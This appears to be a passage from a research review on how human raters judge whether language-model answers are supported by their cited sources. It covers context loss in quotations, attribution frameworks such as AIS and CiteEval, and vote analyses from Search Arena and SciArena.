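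The requirement to quote a source also puts true answers at a disadvantage. Few people publish pages explaining that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so a model that gives this answer has little to quote. It's easy to find a quote for the false answer, because the slogan "Red Bull gives you wings" appears all over the web. The problem largely disappears when someone has debunked the misconception. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, quoting an article that rejects the idea that they use only 10%, and the answer passed on every measure.

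WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues attribute its advantage over the original GPT-3 partly to having instructed contractors to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite's training had no comparable safeguard. The two systems also used different language models and different raters, so the comparison can't show how much the instructions contributed.

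TruthfulQA is designed to be unusually difficult, and answers to ordinary questions are more often true. Some of Sparrow's researchers checked this on 100 conversations in which people had asked Sparrow factual questions. Their raters had judged truth and evidence together, but the researchers separated the two. They first rated each reply for truth using outside sources, ignoring the evidence Sparrow had shown, and then rated whether that evidence was enough to verify the reply. They judged the replies true or mostly true around 80% of the time, though Glaese and colleagues warn that anyone who sets out to find incorrect answers can do so easily.

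## Whether the quotation means the same in its source

Context loss occurs when leaving out the surrounding text changes what an excerpt appears to say. It can mislead even a careful rater about the source. To notice the problem, the rater might need to read just one more sentence or the whole page.

### How far away the missing text is

In the invented sleep example, the missing text is the next sentence. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) gives a milder example from Wikipedia. One sentence states that an Irish ballad, "The Rising of the Moon", "has been in circulation since circa 1865". The next gives 1867 as the earliest verifiable date of publication. A rater who sees only the first sentence will think the date is better established than it is. Showing one sentence on either side of the quotation would supply the missing text in both examples, but the qualifications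 in a scientific paper may be in a limitations section many pages after the result.

Authors also state views in order to reject them. *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2025) discusses a rumour that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. A fact-checking article has to repeat the rumour before explaining that it is part of a scam, and a model could quote that part. A rater needs only the paragraph if the correction follows at once, but may need the whole page if an essay sets out an opponent's position at length before answering it.

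A rater can usually resolve an unclear pronoun or name by reading the paragraph around it or the page's title. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that answered that Ann Veneman had received an award from a Californian university in 2009. The source text referred only to "she" and "Veneman", and three of five annotators decided that it did not fully support the answer. Dates can be harder to resolve, because a sentence such as "Unemployment is at its lowest for ten years" depends on when the author wrote it, which a page may show only at the top or not at all. A missing qualification is harder to notice than an unclear name or date, because the sentence looks complete without it.

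A result that holds for one group can look general when quoted alone. For example, a page might report that a drug halved the risk of a stroke, but mention in an earlier sentence that every patient was over 70. In a news story, the rater would probably find this in the same paragraph, but in a paper, they might have to find the methods section. Tables cause similar problems. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a model read along a row of vote totals and wrote that a man named Churchill had won New York's 1877 state election against the others in the row. The candidates in that row were running for different offices on the same party's ticket, and the rest of Churchill's column suggests that he lost. A rater would need the column headings as well as the row to see the mistake.

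Readers can often recognize fiction and satire from a title or an opening paragraph, as with the novel behind GopherCite's answer about firemen. But GopherCite also quoted a joke article on palm reading whose title, "Here's what the lines on your hands say about you", could belong to a serious guide. The quotation contained an insult, which made it clear that the article was a joke. If GopherCite had quoted a milder sentence, a rater might have had to read the page, or even check what else the site publishes, to recognize the joke.

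Superseded findings are the hardest to classify. If a journal has put a retraction notice at the top of a paper, quoting the paper without the notice is a case of context loss. But if a later study overturned the result and nobody updated the page, the quotation means the same in context as it does alone. The page still supports the claim, so the rater needs other sources to find out that the claim is wrong.

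### When every quotation is fair but the evidence is one-sided

Selective quotation means choosing evidence that favours a claim and leaving out evidence against it. It can cause context loss, as when a model quotes the first sentence about the sleeping aid and omits the second. A rater can find the omitted sentence by reading the page, but this doesn't help when the contrary evidence is somewhere else.

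Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a study whose results several other studies failed to replicate. The quotation may be exact and reflect what the study's authors meant. A rater could read the whole paper and still find the answer convincing, because the paper was published before the replications failed.

This can happen without any intention to mislead. Suppose 20 teams test a treatment that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of getting a positive result by luck. The chance that at least one team gets a positive result is

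$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A model that writes its claim first and then looks for a quotation to support it, as GopherCite does, could well quote that team's paper. The other 19 papers would contradict it, but the rater never sees them.

Menick and colleagues treat contested questions as a special case. On these questions, a model can present one side's view as fact and cite a page by a committed supporter. Seeing more of the page only adds to the false impression, because the whole page supports that view. Menick and colleagues suggest having an opposing model search for quotations against the claim.

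### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues at Google designed the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework. It can test whether a single sentence or a whole document supports a statement. A statement $s$ passes if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to $P$, $s$", where $P$ is the part of the source that the system supplied. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation.

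The test requires a statement that makes sense by itself, and answers in a conversation often don't. In the main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old." Nobody can check that sentence without knowing who "he" is and which moment it refers to. Replacing "he" with "George Harrison" isn't enough, because the sentence still doesn't specify when he was 25.

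Rashkin and colleagues therefore test the sentence's explicature, a term from linguistics for what a sentence literally states once a reader has filled in references from its context. Here it is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." If $c$ is the context of the sentence, including the earlier conversation and the time, and $E(c, s)$ is the explicature, the condition is

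$$s \text{ is attributable to } P \iff \text{a reader affirms “According to } P,\ E(c,s)\text{”}.$$

If $P$ gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date, the answer passes. The reader has to do some arithmetic, but the passage contains all the information needed.

Explicature restores the context of the model's answer but not the context of the source. If $P$ is the single sentence about people who took the sleeping aid, most readers would probably accept "According to this sentence, the supplement lengthens sleep by 40 minutes." If $P$ is the whole page, they would reject it once they read the next sentence. AIS therefore catches context loss only when $P$ is large enough. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, $P$ ranged from one sentence of Wikipedia to an entire news article.

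As in the cross-lingual study that used AIS, annotators saw the source only after saying whether they could interpret the answer. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, because annotators who can see it may unknowingly use it to repair a vague answer. Under the second-stage instructions, annotators had to fail an output that misrepresented the source by "missing important context", which they could do only if they could see that context.

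Annotators could also flag an item as impossible to rate, for instance because the source was too short and contained unresolved references. This kept them from guessing, but it also removed the item from the scores, so the results may exclude some of the clearest cases of context loss.

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad rated the items, with five judgements per item. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. For the question about support, alpha ranged from 0.69, for summaries of news articles, to 0.79. Two of the authors then rated 50 items from each of two tasks and discussed their answers. Agreement between the annotators and these two authors was lower, with an alpha of 0.61 for news summaries and 0.54 for answers in conversations.

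The authors tended to be stricter than the annotators. In the conversations, most disagreements about support arose because the answer and the document named someone differently, for example by full name in one and surname in the other. The agreement among annotators is good enough to show that people can apply the test consistently, but annotators who are lenient in the same way will also agree with each other.

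According to Xing and colleagues, later evaluations rarely use explicature because writing out what each sentence means in context takes a lot of work. Most just compare the sentence with the cited passage. Xing and colleagues tried to bring the context back with less work. They generated explanations for 100 fact-checked claims, hid the citations to one passage in each explanation, and asked annotators to find every sentence that should cite it. This required annotators to read each sentence as part of the whole explanation.

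For the best system, which used GPT-4, the overlap between the annotators' choices and the original citations was about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xing and colleagues conclude that a good proportion of the citations were inaccurate. Some of the shortfall from 1 could also come from annotators' mistakes, or from two passages supporting the same sentence. Like explicature, the method restores the context of the answer but leaves the evidence as a set of separate passages.

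### Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone

A developer could add the missing information to the excerpt instead of showing raters more of the page. Choi and colleagues call this decontextualization. A rewritten sentence is valid if readers can interpret it on its own and it is true under the same conditions as the original in context. For example, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" is rewritten to name the Croatia national football team and the FIFA World Cup.

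Annotators made these changes by replacing pronouns, completing names, removing connecting words such as "therefore", and adding phrases such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" to show where a statement applied. In the main set of sentences, all from Wikipedia, about 60% needed edits and 31% already stood alone. Annotators judged that the remaining 9% couldn't be rewritten with minor changes, often because the sentence was part of a story or relied heavily on the few sentences before it.

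*Get the gist?* (2023) covers later work on decontextualizing sentences with large language models and only a few examples. It distinguishes this task from summarization because a decontextualized sentence has to make sense without any context, while a summary may still depend on context such as the query it answers.

For a rater, this would solve the Veneman problem, since the excerpt would include her full name, but it would not reliably solve the sleep problem. "In the study, participants who took the supplement slept 40 minutes longer than those who did not" is a valid rewrite, and it is as misleading as the original. Readers infer that the supplement caused the difference, and Choi and colleagues' definition deliberately excludes what a sentence only implies. In their football example, someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, and the reply about the 2018 final implies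 that it hasn't. A valid rewrite keeps the facts about the final but doesn't have to keep the implied "no".

The definition also counts only the sentences before the target as context, so a rewriter who follows it exactly has no reason to add a qualification from the sentence after. The annotators could see the whole article, and the software could see the rest of the paragraph, but they were asked to make the sentence clear, not to look for later text that weakened it.

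Even making a sentence clear out of context is hard. Choi and colleagues compared human and machine rewrites of 100 sentences that needed editing. Experts judged 78.5% of the human rewrites sufficiently and correctly decontextualized, compared with 67.5% of those from the best model, a version of Google's T5. Current models would probably do better. People also disagreed about which sentences they could rewrite at all, partly because a sentence that is clear to one reader may be obscure to another who knows less about the subject. Kappa, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51 among experts and only 0.30 among the crowd annotators.

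Wikipedia text is also relatively easy to decontextualize. In an earlier pilot, Choi and colleagues found news and literary writing much harder. Within Wikipedia, crowd annotators had more difficulty with medical and mathematical articles than with articles on popular history or culture. The method would therefore work less well for a developer who needs ratings of medical answers.

An edited quotation no longer passes the verbatim check, so a rater would need to see the original beside it or trust whoever made the changes.

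Choi and colleagues showed raters two presentations of the same answer for each of 150 questions. Raters preferred the rewritten sentence to the full paragraph 850 times and the paragraph 456 times, with 234 ties. They preferred the paragraph for the question about the Irish ballad, which Choi and colleagues attributed to irrelevant information in the rewrite about the battle that the ballad recounts. But raters also leaned towards the paragraph over the unedited sentence, which had no such addition, so the verifiable date in the paragraph's next sentence may have mattered to them. The study measured which answer people wanted to read, and readers can't notice that a qualification has been left out if they don't know it existed.

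### Showing raters everything the system retrieved

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, criticise AIS for judging a citation only against the cited passages. In their example, an answer explains inertia and cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script supports the sentence, so the citation passes, even though the system had also retrieved a better source. Conversely, a strict test fails a citation that supports only part of a sentence, although it may be the best that the system had.

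Their annotators therefore saw the user's query, up to ten retrieved passages and the full answer. After reading all the passages, they took the answer one sentence at a time:

1. They classified where the sentence came from: the query, the retrieved passages, earlier sentences in the answer, or the model's own knowledge.
2. If it came at least partly from the passages, they edited its citations. They could delete one that was irrelevant, redundant or worse than an available alternative, and they could add one that supplied missing evidence, replaced a weaker source or made the sentence more credible.
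3. They rated the original citations from 1 to 5, using their edits as a guide.

The first step prevents a sentence from failing for lacking a citation it doesn't need. If an answer has already said how many calories a biscuit and its filling contain, the next sentence can subtract one from the other without a citation. Annotators traced 87.0% of sentences to the retrieved passages and 9.3% to earlier sentences in the answer.

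Three people rated each of 1,200 answers from four models. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.980 for the source of each sentence and 0.774 for the ratings. The second figure is similar to the agreement that Rashkin and colleagues reported, although this study used a five-point scale and theirs had two points. Most sentences had a high average rating, and 62.0% of ratings were in the top category, compared with 10.3% in the bottom one. Annotators kept the existing citation in 67.8% of the recorded decisions on citations. The most common change, at 11.3%, was to add missing evidence.

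Xu and colleagues also built an automatic evaluator that follows the same steps. Its scores for individual sentences correlated with the human ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.41 for an automatic version of AIS. That gap overstates the value of the extra context, partly because the AIS version ran on an older model. Another method that used only the cited passages reached 0.61 with GPT-4o, the model behind the new evaluator. The human raters had also followed CiteEval's guidelines, which penalise faults such as redundant citations that AIS was not designed to measure.

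The protocol's main weakness in detecting context loss is that it uses retrieved passages rather than whole pages. The retrieval software supplies fixed-size pieces of text, and a piece could end right after the first sentence about the sleeping aid. Ten such pieces may contain more words than the page and still omit the relevant sentence.

The retrieved passages may help an annotator notice selective quotation more than the page would. If the software has retrieved both a positive study and a failed replication, the annotator sees them together. But the protocol gives the annotator no obvious way to record the conflict. None of the six edits adds a passage because it contradicts the sentence, and the edit labelled "misleading" is for irrelevant citations. The annotator might lower the rating anyway, but the guidelines tie it to missing, unnecessary or inaccurate citations. If the software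 never retrieved the replication, the annotator is no more likely to learn of it than a rater who sees one quotation.

### Where the context should end

One could object that context has no natural limit. A rater could go on to read the next sentence, the rest of the page, the study that the page describes, and every other study on the question, and any of these could change the rater's mind. If every stopping point is arbitrary, a developer might as well show raters only the excerpt, which costs the least.

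When raters judge whether a cited document supports a claim, the end of that document is a reasonable place to stop reading, though references to other documents can make this limit less clear. No amount of reading can guarantee that nothing relevant remains, but much of what lies outside the document bears on whether the claim is true, not on whether the document supports it. For example, a failed replication published elsewhere makes a study less believable without changing what the study reported.

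A protocol can set how much a rater must read. Rashkin and colleagues "purposefully limited the availability of context" in their definition, so readers may use the earlier conversation and the time, but no other background about the people speaking. Xu and colleagues stop at ten passages. Such limits are partly arbitrary, but they let raters work from the same material and make clear to anyone who uses the ratings what "supported" covers.

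Some arbitrary limits on how much of a source raters read are better than others. Requiring raters to read the title, the date and the paragraph around the quotation may be as arbitrary as letting them stop at the excerpt, but they will then see any qualification in that paragraph that the model left out of the quotation.

By the end of Rashkin and colleagues' study, annotators spent an average of 73 seconds on an answer in a conversation and 264 seconds on a summary that they had to check against a whole news article. The tasks differed in other ways, but Rashkin and colleagues think the summaries took longer mainly because there was more context to read.

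A paragraph of context will often be enough. In Choi and colleagues' pilot, annotators needed the full document for only 10–20% of sentences. Raters probably need it more often, because those annotators were working out what a sentence meant, and a rater also has to find any later text that undermines it. How much text a rater needs also depends on the source. One paragraph may be enough for an encyclopedia article that states its facts plainly, but a rater checking a medical trial needs at least the description of the patients and the section on limitations.

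## Whether people open the source when they can

GopherCite's raters had to judge the quotation alone. Other raters and voters can click through to the cited page, but their ratings reflect what it contains only if they open it and take what they find into account.

The second sentence of the invented page about the sleeping aid says that the effect disappeared once the groups were matched for age. A rater with a working link to the page may never click it. Another may click, recognise the quoted sentence and go back without reading the next one. A third may read both sentences and still prefer the answer because it is clearer than the alternative. All three give the same rating, so nobody can tell from the rating alone what each rater did.

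Describing the interface is enough to show that raters were allowed to open a source, but researchers have to log clicks or watch people work to find out whether they did. Even a click doesn't prove that the rater read the relevant line. To learn whether reading the page changed ratings, researchers could collect a rating before and after each person reads it, or randomly assign some raters to read the page and others to see only the excerpt. Studies of votes have less evidence because they start from people's final choices and look for signs that the citations influenced them.

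### What the votes on Search Arena show

Search Arena is a public website where a visitor types a question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. The answers contain clickable citations and an expandable list of references, so voters could open the sources, but they could also vote at any time without clicking on anything. Miroyan and colleagues say they collected the models' identities, the votes, the conversations and system records such as the web addresses each model retrieved. They do not list visitors' clicks, and their published analysis relates votes to features of the answers.

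That analysis uses a Bradley-Terry regression, named after the two statisticians who proposed the underlying model in 1952. The basic version gives each language model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between the two strengths, using the same curve as WebGPT's reward model. Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers, such as the number of citations. With one added feature, the formula is

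$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta d)}},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models and $d$ is the difference between their answers on that feature, on a normalised scale. Software finds the strengths and the coefficient $\beta$ that best fit all the votes together. If the number of citations makes no difference once the models' strengths are taken into account, $\beta$ will be close to zero. If answers with more citations win more often than the strengths predict, it will be positive.

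The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. When two equally strong models compete and one answer leads by one unit on the normalised scale, that answer should win about 55% of the time. This advantage is modest and smaller than the one for length, where a coefficient of 0.334 gives 58%. The citation effect was largest when people asked for analysis, and was not significant when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. People can sometimes test practical advice by trying it, which may make references less important to them.

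Miroyan and colleagues then examined whether it mattered if the citations supported the claims. They sampled about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request and downloaded the cited pages they could, collecting more than 20,000 documents from 780 conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims, paired each claim with the page it cited and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Human experts checked some of the labels. The researchers added the number of pairs with each label to the regression.

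The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting pairs and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. With either coefficient, a model with a one-unit lead over an equally strong model would win about 57% of the time. The number of contradicting pairs had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations and may be influenced by the mere presence of citations.

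This pattern would likely appear if most voters did not open the pages, but it could also have other causes. The researchers inspected the cases labeled "irrelevant" and found that they included sources loosely related to the claim, and claims that differed subtly from what the page said. A voter could open such a page, see that it was about the right topic and be satisfied. The nearly equal coefficients might therefore come partly from people who opened the source and skimmed it.

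The two coefficients might also reflect how much an answer contains. An answer with 20 cited claims will usually have more supporting pairs and more irrelevant pairs than one with five. If voters like thorough answers, both coefficients could be positive even if nobody looks at the citations. Miroyan and colleagues did fit a version that included length, citation count and source type together, and used it to adjust the models' rankings. The models' scores moved closer together, especially among models from the same company, so these features are associated with much of the difference between the models.

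Models that search more widely also tend to cite more. A version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that used a large amount of search material won 63.9% of its comparisons, while a version that used a medium amount won 57.6%. Voters may have preferred the information in the extra material, which also made the list of references longer. The regression adjusts for each version's average strength, but not for how well it searched on a particular question.

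The result for contradicting pairs is even harder to interpret. It was not significant, which means the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. If few answers contained contradictions, the estimate would be imprecise however much voters cared about the ones they noticed.

Voters' preferences for certain kinds of sites don't show whether they opened the sources either. With the number of citations held constant, voters tended to prefer answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow, community platforms and social media, and to reject answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too long and broad, or too slow to cover recent events. A voter might learn this by opening the article. But in their example, a question about sports news, the preferred answer cited a news outlet and had more recent information, which a voter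 could see by reading the two answers.

The votes contain some information about quality. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely correlational" and call for controlled studies of what causes these preferences.

### When the voters are researchers

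Votes from researchers show a different pattern. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. The 102 researchers recruited for it cast 20,832 votes. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour of training.

The platform also removes some differences between answers that complicate Search Arena. It retrieves 30 passages from papers and gives them to both models, so neither can win by searching better. The models write in plain text, and another model standardises the format. Zhao and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression, using OpenAI's o4-mini to label the citations. They put irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category.

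| Feature of the answer | Coefficient on Search Arena | Coefficient on SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting) |
| More contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The number of citations barely mattered to the researchers who voted, and whether the citations were good or bad mattered much more. Between equally strong models, a one-unit lead in supporting citations corresponds to winning about 54% of the time, and a one-unit lead in unsupported citations corresponds to winning about 46% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their voters clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations.

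These voters may have opened the papers, but they could also have recognised a bad citation without doing so. A researcher who asks about their own field may already know the cited paper and be able to identify it from the name and year in the text. They may also notice that a claim about a familiar experiment is wrong. An ordinary visitor to Search Arena who asks about an unfamiliar subject lacks this knowledge, so the two groups could vote differently even if they opened sources equally often.

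Unsupported citations may also accompany other faults. Zhao and colleagues found that poor answers on SciArena often misrepresented the papers they cited, but also misused technical terms, lacked detail or failed to address the question. A voter who rejects an answer because it misuses a term will often be rejecting bad citations as well. The regression adjusts for each model's average strength, but this doesn't solve the problem when a usually good model gives a poor answer.

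The researchers' votes were consistent. On 400 comparisons, a second expert from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time. When researchers judged their own examples again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. This is good evidence that they had stable reasons for their choices, but they could have applied the same standards consistently without opening any papers.

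Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, describe in more detail what these voters preferred. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, leaving out ties and answers without citations. They added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of questions based on academic survey articles. The ResearchQA annotators came from a pool of 31 people described as PhD annotators. Hou and colleagues say that annotators for both datasets "had access to the cited sources", but their regressions relate people's choices to features of the answers, so they don't show how many sources anyone opened.

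Their main refinement is to separate the number of citations from their diversity. If an answer cites $n$ different sources and a share $p_i$ of its citations go to source $i$, its diversity is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

An answer with four citations scores 2 if each is to a different paper, and about 0.81 if three are to one paper and the fourth is to another. The score is therefore high when an answer spreads its citations over many papers and low when it relies mainly on one or two.

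Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a regression whose baseline and effect sizes can differ between groups, such as subjects or pairs of language models. They adjusted for each answer's length and for how much of its content was missing from the other answer. They report each effect as the change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation.

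On SciArena, greater diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5), while more citations lowered it by 3.5 points (1.8 to 5.3). Answers with more content that the other lacked gained 4.2 points. Neither the age of the cited papers nor length made a significant difference. The evidence for the citation penalty is stronger than for the diversity effect, which is small and barely distinguishable from zero.

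The effects in ResearchQA had the same signs but were larger. Diversity was associated with a gain of 11.7 points and more citations with a loss of 6.5, although the interval for citations only narrowly excludes zero. Length had the largest effect, a gain of 21.4 points. These figures are less precise because the sample is small, and they may not hold for other language models because every comparison is between the same two.

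ResearchQA's annotators also penalised mismatched references by 10.1 points. For instance, the text might contain a citation numbered 7 when the reference list stops at 6, or the list might include a paper that the text never cites. The penalty shows that the annotators paid attention to references, but not that they opened the papers, because anyone can find a mismatch by comparing the text with the list.

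The preference for diverse citations doesn't require opening them either. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena comparisons to four language models that had no access to the sources. Greater citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points among the models, compared with 1.8 points among the human voters. People may have had other reasons for the same preference, but the models' choices show that the text of the answers is enough to produce it.

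### Why more citations help in one analysis and hurt in another

Zhao and colleagues found that SciArena voters slightly preferred more citations, while Hou and colleagues found that they preferred fewer. Converted to the same units, the first result is a gain of about one percentage point, assuming equally strong models and a normalised lead of one unit. The second is a loss of 3.5 points. Both analyses use researchers' votes, so a difference between experts and the public can't explain why the results have opposite signs.

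The most likely explanation is that the regressions hold different things constant. Suppose one answer cites four papers once each, and another cites the same four papers twice each. Both have a diversity score of 2, but the second has eight citations instead of four. Because Hou and colleagues adjust for diversity, their coefficient for citation count compares answers like these, where the extra citations mostly repeat papers already cited. Readers might find that repetition distracting.

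Now suppose the second answer cites eight different papers. Its diversity score rises to 3 along with its citation count. In a regression without a separate measure of diversity, the coefficient for citation count combines any benefit from the four new papers with any annoyance from the clutter, so it can be slightly positive even if readers dislike repetition. Hou and colleagues also adjusted for length and unique content, and left out ties, which Zhao and colleagues counted as half a win for each side. Any of these choices could have contributed to the difference.

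The gap between SciArena and Search Arena probably has other causes too. Search Arena's 11,650 users came from 136 countries and could ask about anything. Only about a fifth of their requests were for simple facts. Its models searched the open web, where an extra citation might add a useful news report or video. On SciArena, every citation comes from the same set of academic passages, so a longer reference list may add little that an expert wants. Voters who dislike clutter and voters who want wide coverage can therefore both be judging sensibly.

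Instructions also matter, because a rater who opens a page and finds a problem must still decide how much weight to give it. WebGPT's contractors had guidelines that ranked unsupported information as more serious than other faults. Voters on SciArena are asked to choose the answer that best satisfies their need for information. Hou and colleagues note that many projects collecting preferences leave the criteria vague, particularly when the annotators are experts, and that experts can also make lazy judgements about citations. They recommend clearer instructions, and tools that help annotators find the relevant parts of a source.

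An experiment by Hou and colleagues could be adapted to test whether people open links. They took answers from ResearchQA and swapped the web addresses in the reference lists, so that each title might lead to the wrong paper, but left the answers and titles unchanged. The four language models couldn't follow the links, and their preference for the altered answer fell by only two to four points, which was significant for two of the models. A much larger fall among human raters would suggest that many of them had clicked. If there were little or no fall, that would suggest they hadn't clicked or hadn't cared, and a log of clicks could distinguish between the two.

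### What happened when researchers recorded checking

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, come closer to observing this behaviour directly. In a live experiment, they gave participants a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. They recorded whether participants checked the citations and asked them how much they trusted the answers.

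Participants trusted answers more when citations were present, even when the citations were random. This is stronger evidence than the votes on Search Arena that citations can be persuasive in themselves, because an answer with many citations on Search Arena may also have been better researched. A random citation doesn't make an answer more accurate or complete, so the increase in trust most plausibly came from the impression that a source supported the answer.

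Participants who checked the citations reported less trust. They may have been disappointed by the sources they opened, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. If the first explanation is right, this is the best evidence here that people who open a source change their judgement because of what they find.

Ding and colleagues based their study on the second interpretation, which they call an anti-monitoring framework. People usually monitor those they distrust and leave alone those they trust. The framework predicts that trust will be higher when citations are present and lower when people check them, and the results fit both predictions. The results would also fit the first interpretation, because Ding and colleagues describe recording who checked the citations, not assigning some participants to check them.

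Comparing random citations with relevant ones can help separate the two explanations. If checking lowers trust because of what people find, trust should fall more after they check a random citation than after they check a relevant one. If people check because they are already suspicious, those who check should report less trust than those who don't, by a similar amount for both kinds of citation. Assigning people at random to open the sources would be a more reliable test, since their suspicion would no longer affect who checks.

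Even if checking sources clearly affected people's trust, it wouldn't necessarily affect their ratings in the same way. A person comparing two answers has to choose between them even if they distrust both, so checking may not change their preference if it makes them doubt each answer equally. Checking can also improve a vote without lowering trust overall, when one answer's sources support its claims and the other's don't.

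### How much time checking takes

Checking sources also takes time, which gives people a practical reason not to open them. On Search Arena, answers to simple factual questions had an average of 5.7 citations each, so a voter would have to open about 11 pages to check every source in both answers. At one minute per page, which is short for a long document, this would take about 11 minutes, while voting without checking takes one click.

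Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured how the effort of checking an answer depends on the way it uses its sources. Their spectrum runs from systems that list passages from web pages, as a search engine does, to systems that write freely and may add claims that the cited sources don't contain. In between, a system can join exact quotations into an answer, paraphrase them, or write a shorter answer that draws conclusions from them without adding anything new.

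They used GPT-4 to produce these versions from the same quotations, and also tested Google's Gemini and a system in which software found citations after GPT-4 had answered. The test covered 480 questions, including ordinary Google searches and requests for medical advice. The researchers timed 31 annotators, recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing service, as they judged whether the citations attached to a sentence supported everything in it.

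Because some people read faster than others, the researchers compared each annotator's times with that person's own average for quoted answers:

$$\text{relative time} = \frac{\text{time to check this sentence}}{\text{same person's average time for a sentence from a quoted answer}}.$$

No annotator checked citations for the same question in more than one version, so nobody could save time by remembering the sources.

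In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, annotators took more than 40% longer to check paraphrased quotations than the quotations themselves. Sentences from the system that found its citations after writing the answer took about three times as long to check as the quotations.

The difference makes sense because a reader can match a quotation with its source word for word. Worledge and colleagues note that the reader then only has to check whether the quotation was taken out of context. With a paraphrase, the reader also has to decide whether the new wording means the same thing. A sentence that combines several sources takes even more work to check. The slowest system averaged 3.14 citations per cited sentence, compared with 1.19 in the quoted version.

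The number of citations doesn't fully explain how long checking took. Gemini gave only one citation per cited sentence, but its sentences still took longer to check than any of the versions made from the shared quotations. One reason may be that its citations often failed to support the whole sentence. Readers can stop once they find a supporting line, but they have to read the entire passage to be confident that there isn't one.

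These times may understate how long it takes to check an ordinary web citation. In the versions made from shared quotations, each citation led to a quotation within a passage of about 1,000 characters, while a reader who follows a link usually has to find the right part of a whole page. The annotators were also paid for a task that required checking, so the study measures how long checking takes but not how often people would do it by choice. The systems date from 2024, and newer ones may be easier or harder to check.

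Annotators tended to find the versions that took longest to check the most useful. A list of exact quotations about blood sugar tests is easy to verify but tedious to read, and a short answer that combines them is more convenient. Raters who aren't required to check the claims have a good reason to prefer the short answer, even though it would take longer to verify.

People may be more willing to spend that time when an answer matters to them. In a survey of 200 people, Worledge and colleagues found that respondents preferred search engines to language models without citations for high-stakes questions. Their reasons included reliability and access to sources. They preferred language models for lower-stakes research tasks. What people say they prefer may differ from what they do. But if the survey is roughly right, someone asking about their own medication has more reason to open a source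 than someone trying out two chatbots with a question about football. In that case, a developer can't assume that votes from people trying out chatbots reflect how someone would check an answer about their medication.

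## How far apparent support departs from actual support

Apparent support is the share of claims that raters mark as supported after seeing whatever the developer shows them. Actual support is the share that the cited sources establish on a careful reading. The gap is apparent support minus actual support, so a positive gap means raters accept more claims than the sources support.

In an invented example of 100 claims, the sources support 70. Raters who see only excerpts accept 60 of those 70 but also 15 of the other 30.

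| | Raters accept | Raters reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports the claim | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Source does not support it | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Raters judged 75 of 100 claims to be supported by their sources, and 70 actually were, so apparent support exceeds actual support by 5 percentage points. Of the 75 claims raters accepted, 15 lack source support, a false-support rate of 20%. Raters also rejected 10 of the 70 supported claims, a missed-support rate of about 14%. They were wrong about 25 claims in all, but the gap is only 5 points because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

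The gap is small because the two kinds of error partly cancel. If $a$ is apparent support, $s$ is actual support, $f$ is the false-support rate and $m$ is the missed-support rate, then

$$a - s = af - sm.$$

In the example, $af$ is 0.15 and $sm$ is 0.10. If raters wrongly accepted 20 claims and wrongly rejected 20, the gap would be zero, but 29% of the claims they accepted would lack support. An excerpt can easily cause either kind of error. The quotation about the sleeping aid leads raters to accept a claim that its page doesn't support. GopherCite's quotation about Castleford led raters to reject a claim that its page probably did support.

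If apparent support is 75% and actual support is 70%, the false-support rate could be anywhere from 7% to 40%. Out of 100 claims, it would be 7% if raters accepted all 70 supported claims and five unsupported ones, and 40% if they accepted all 30 unsupported claims and 45 supported ones. Measuring the rate requires judging the same claims both from the excerpts and from the sources.

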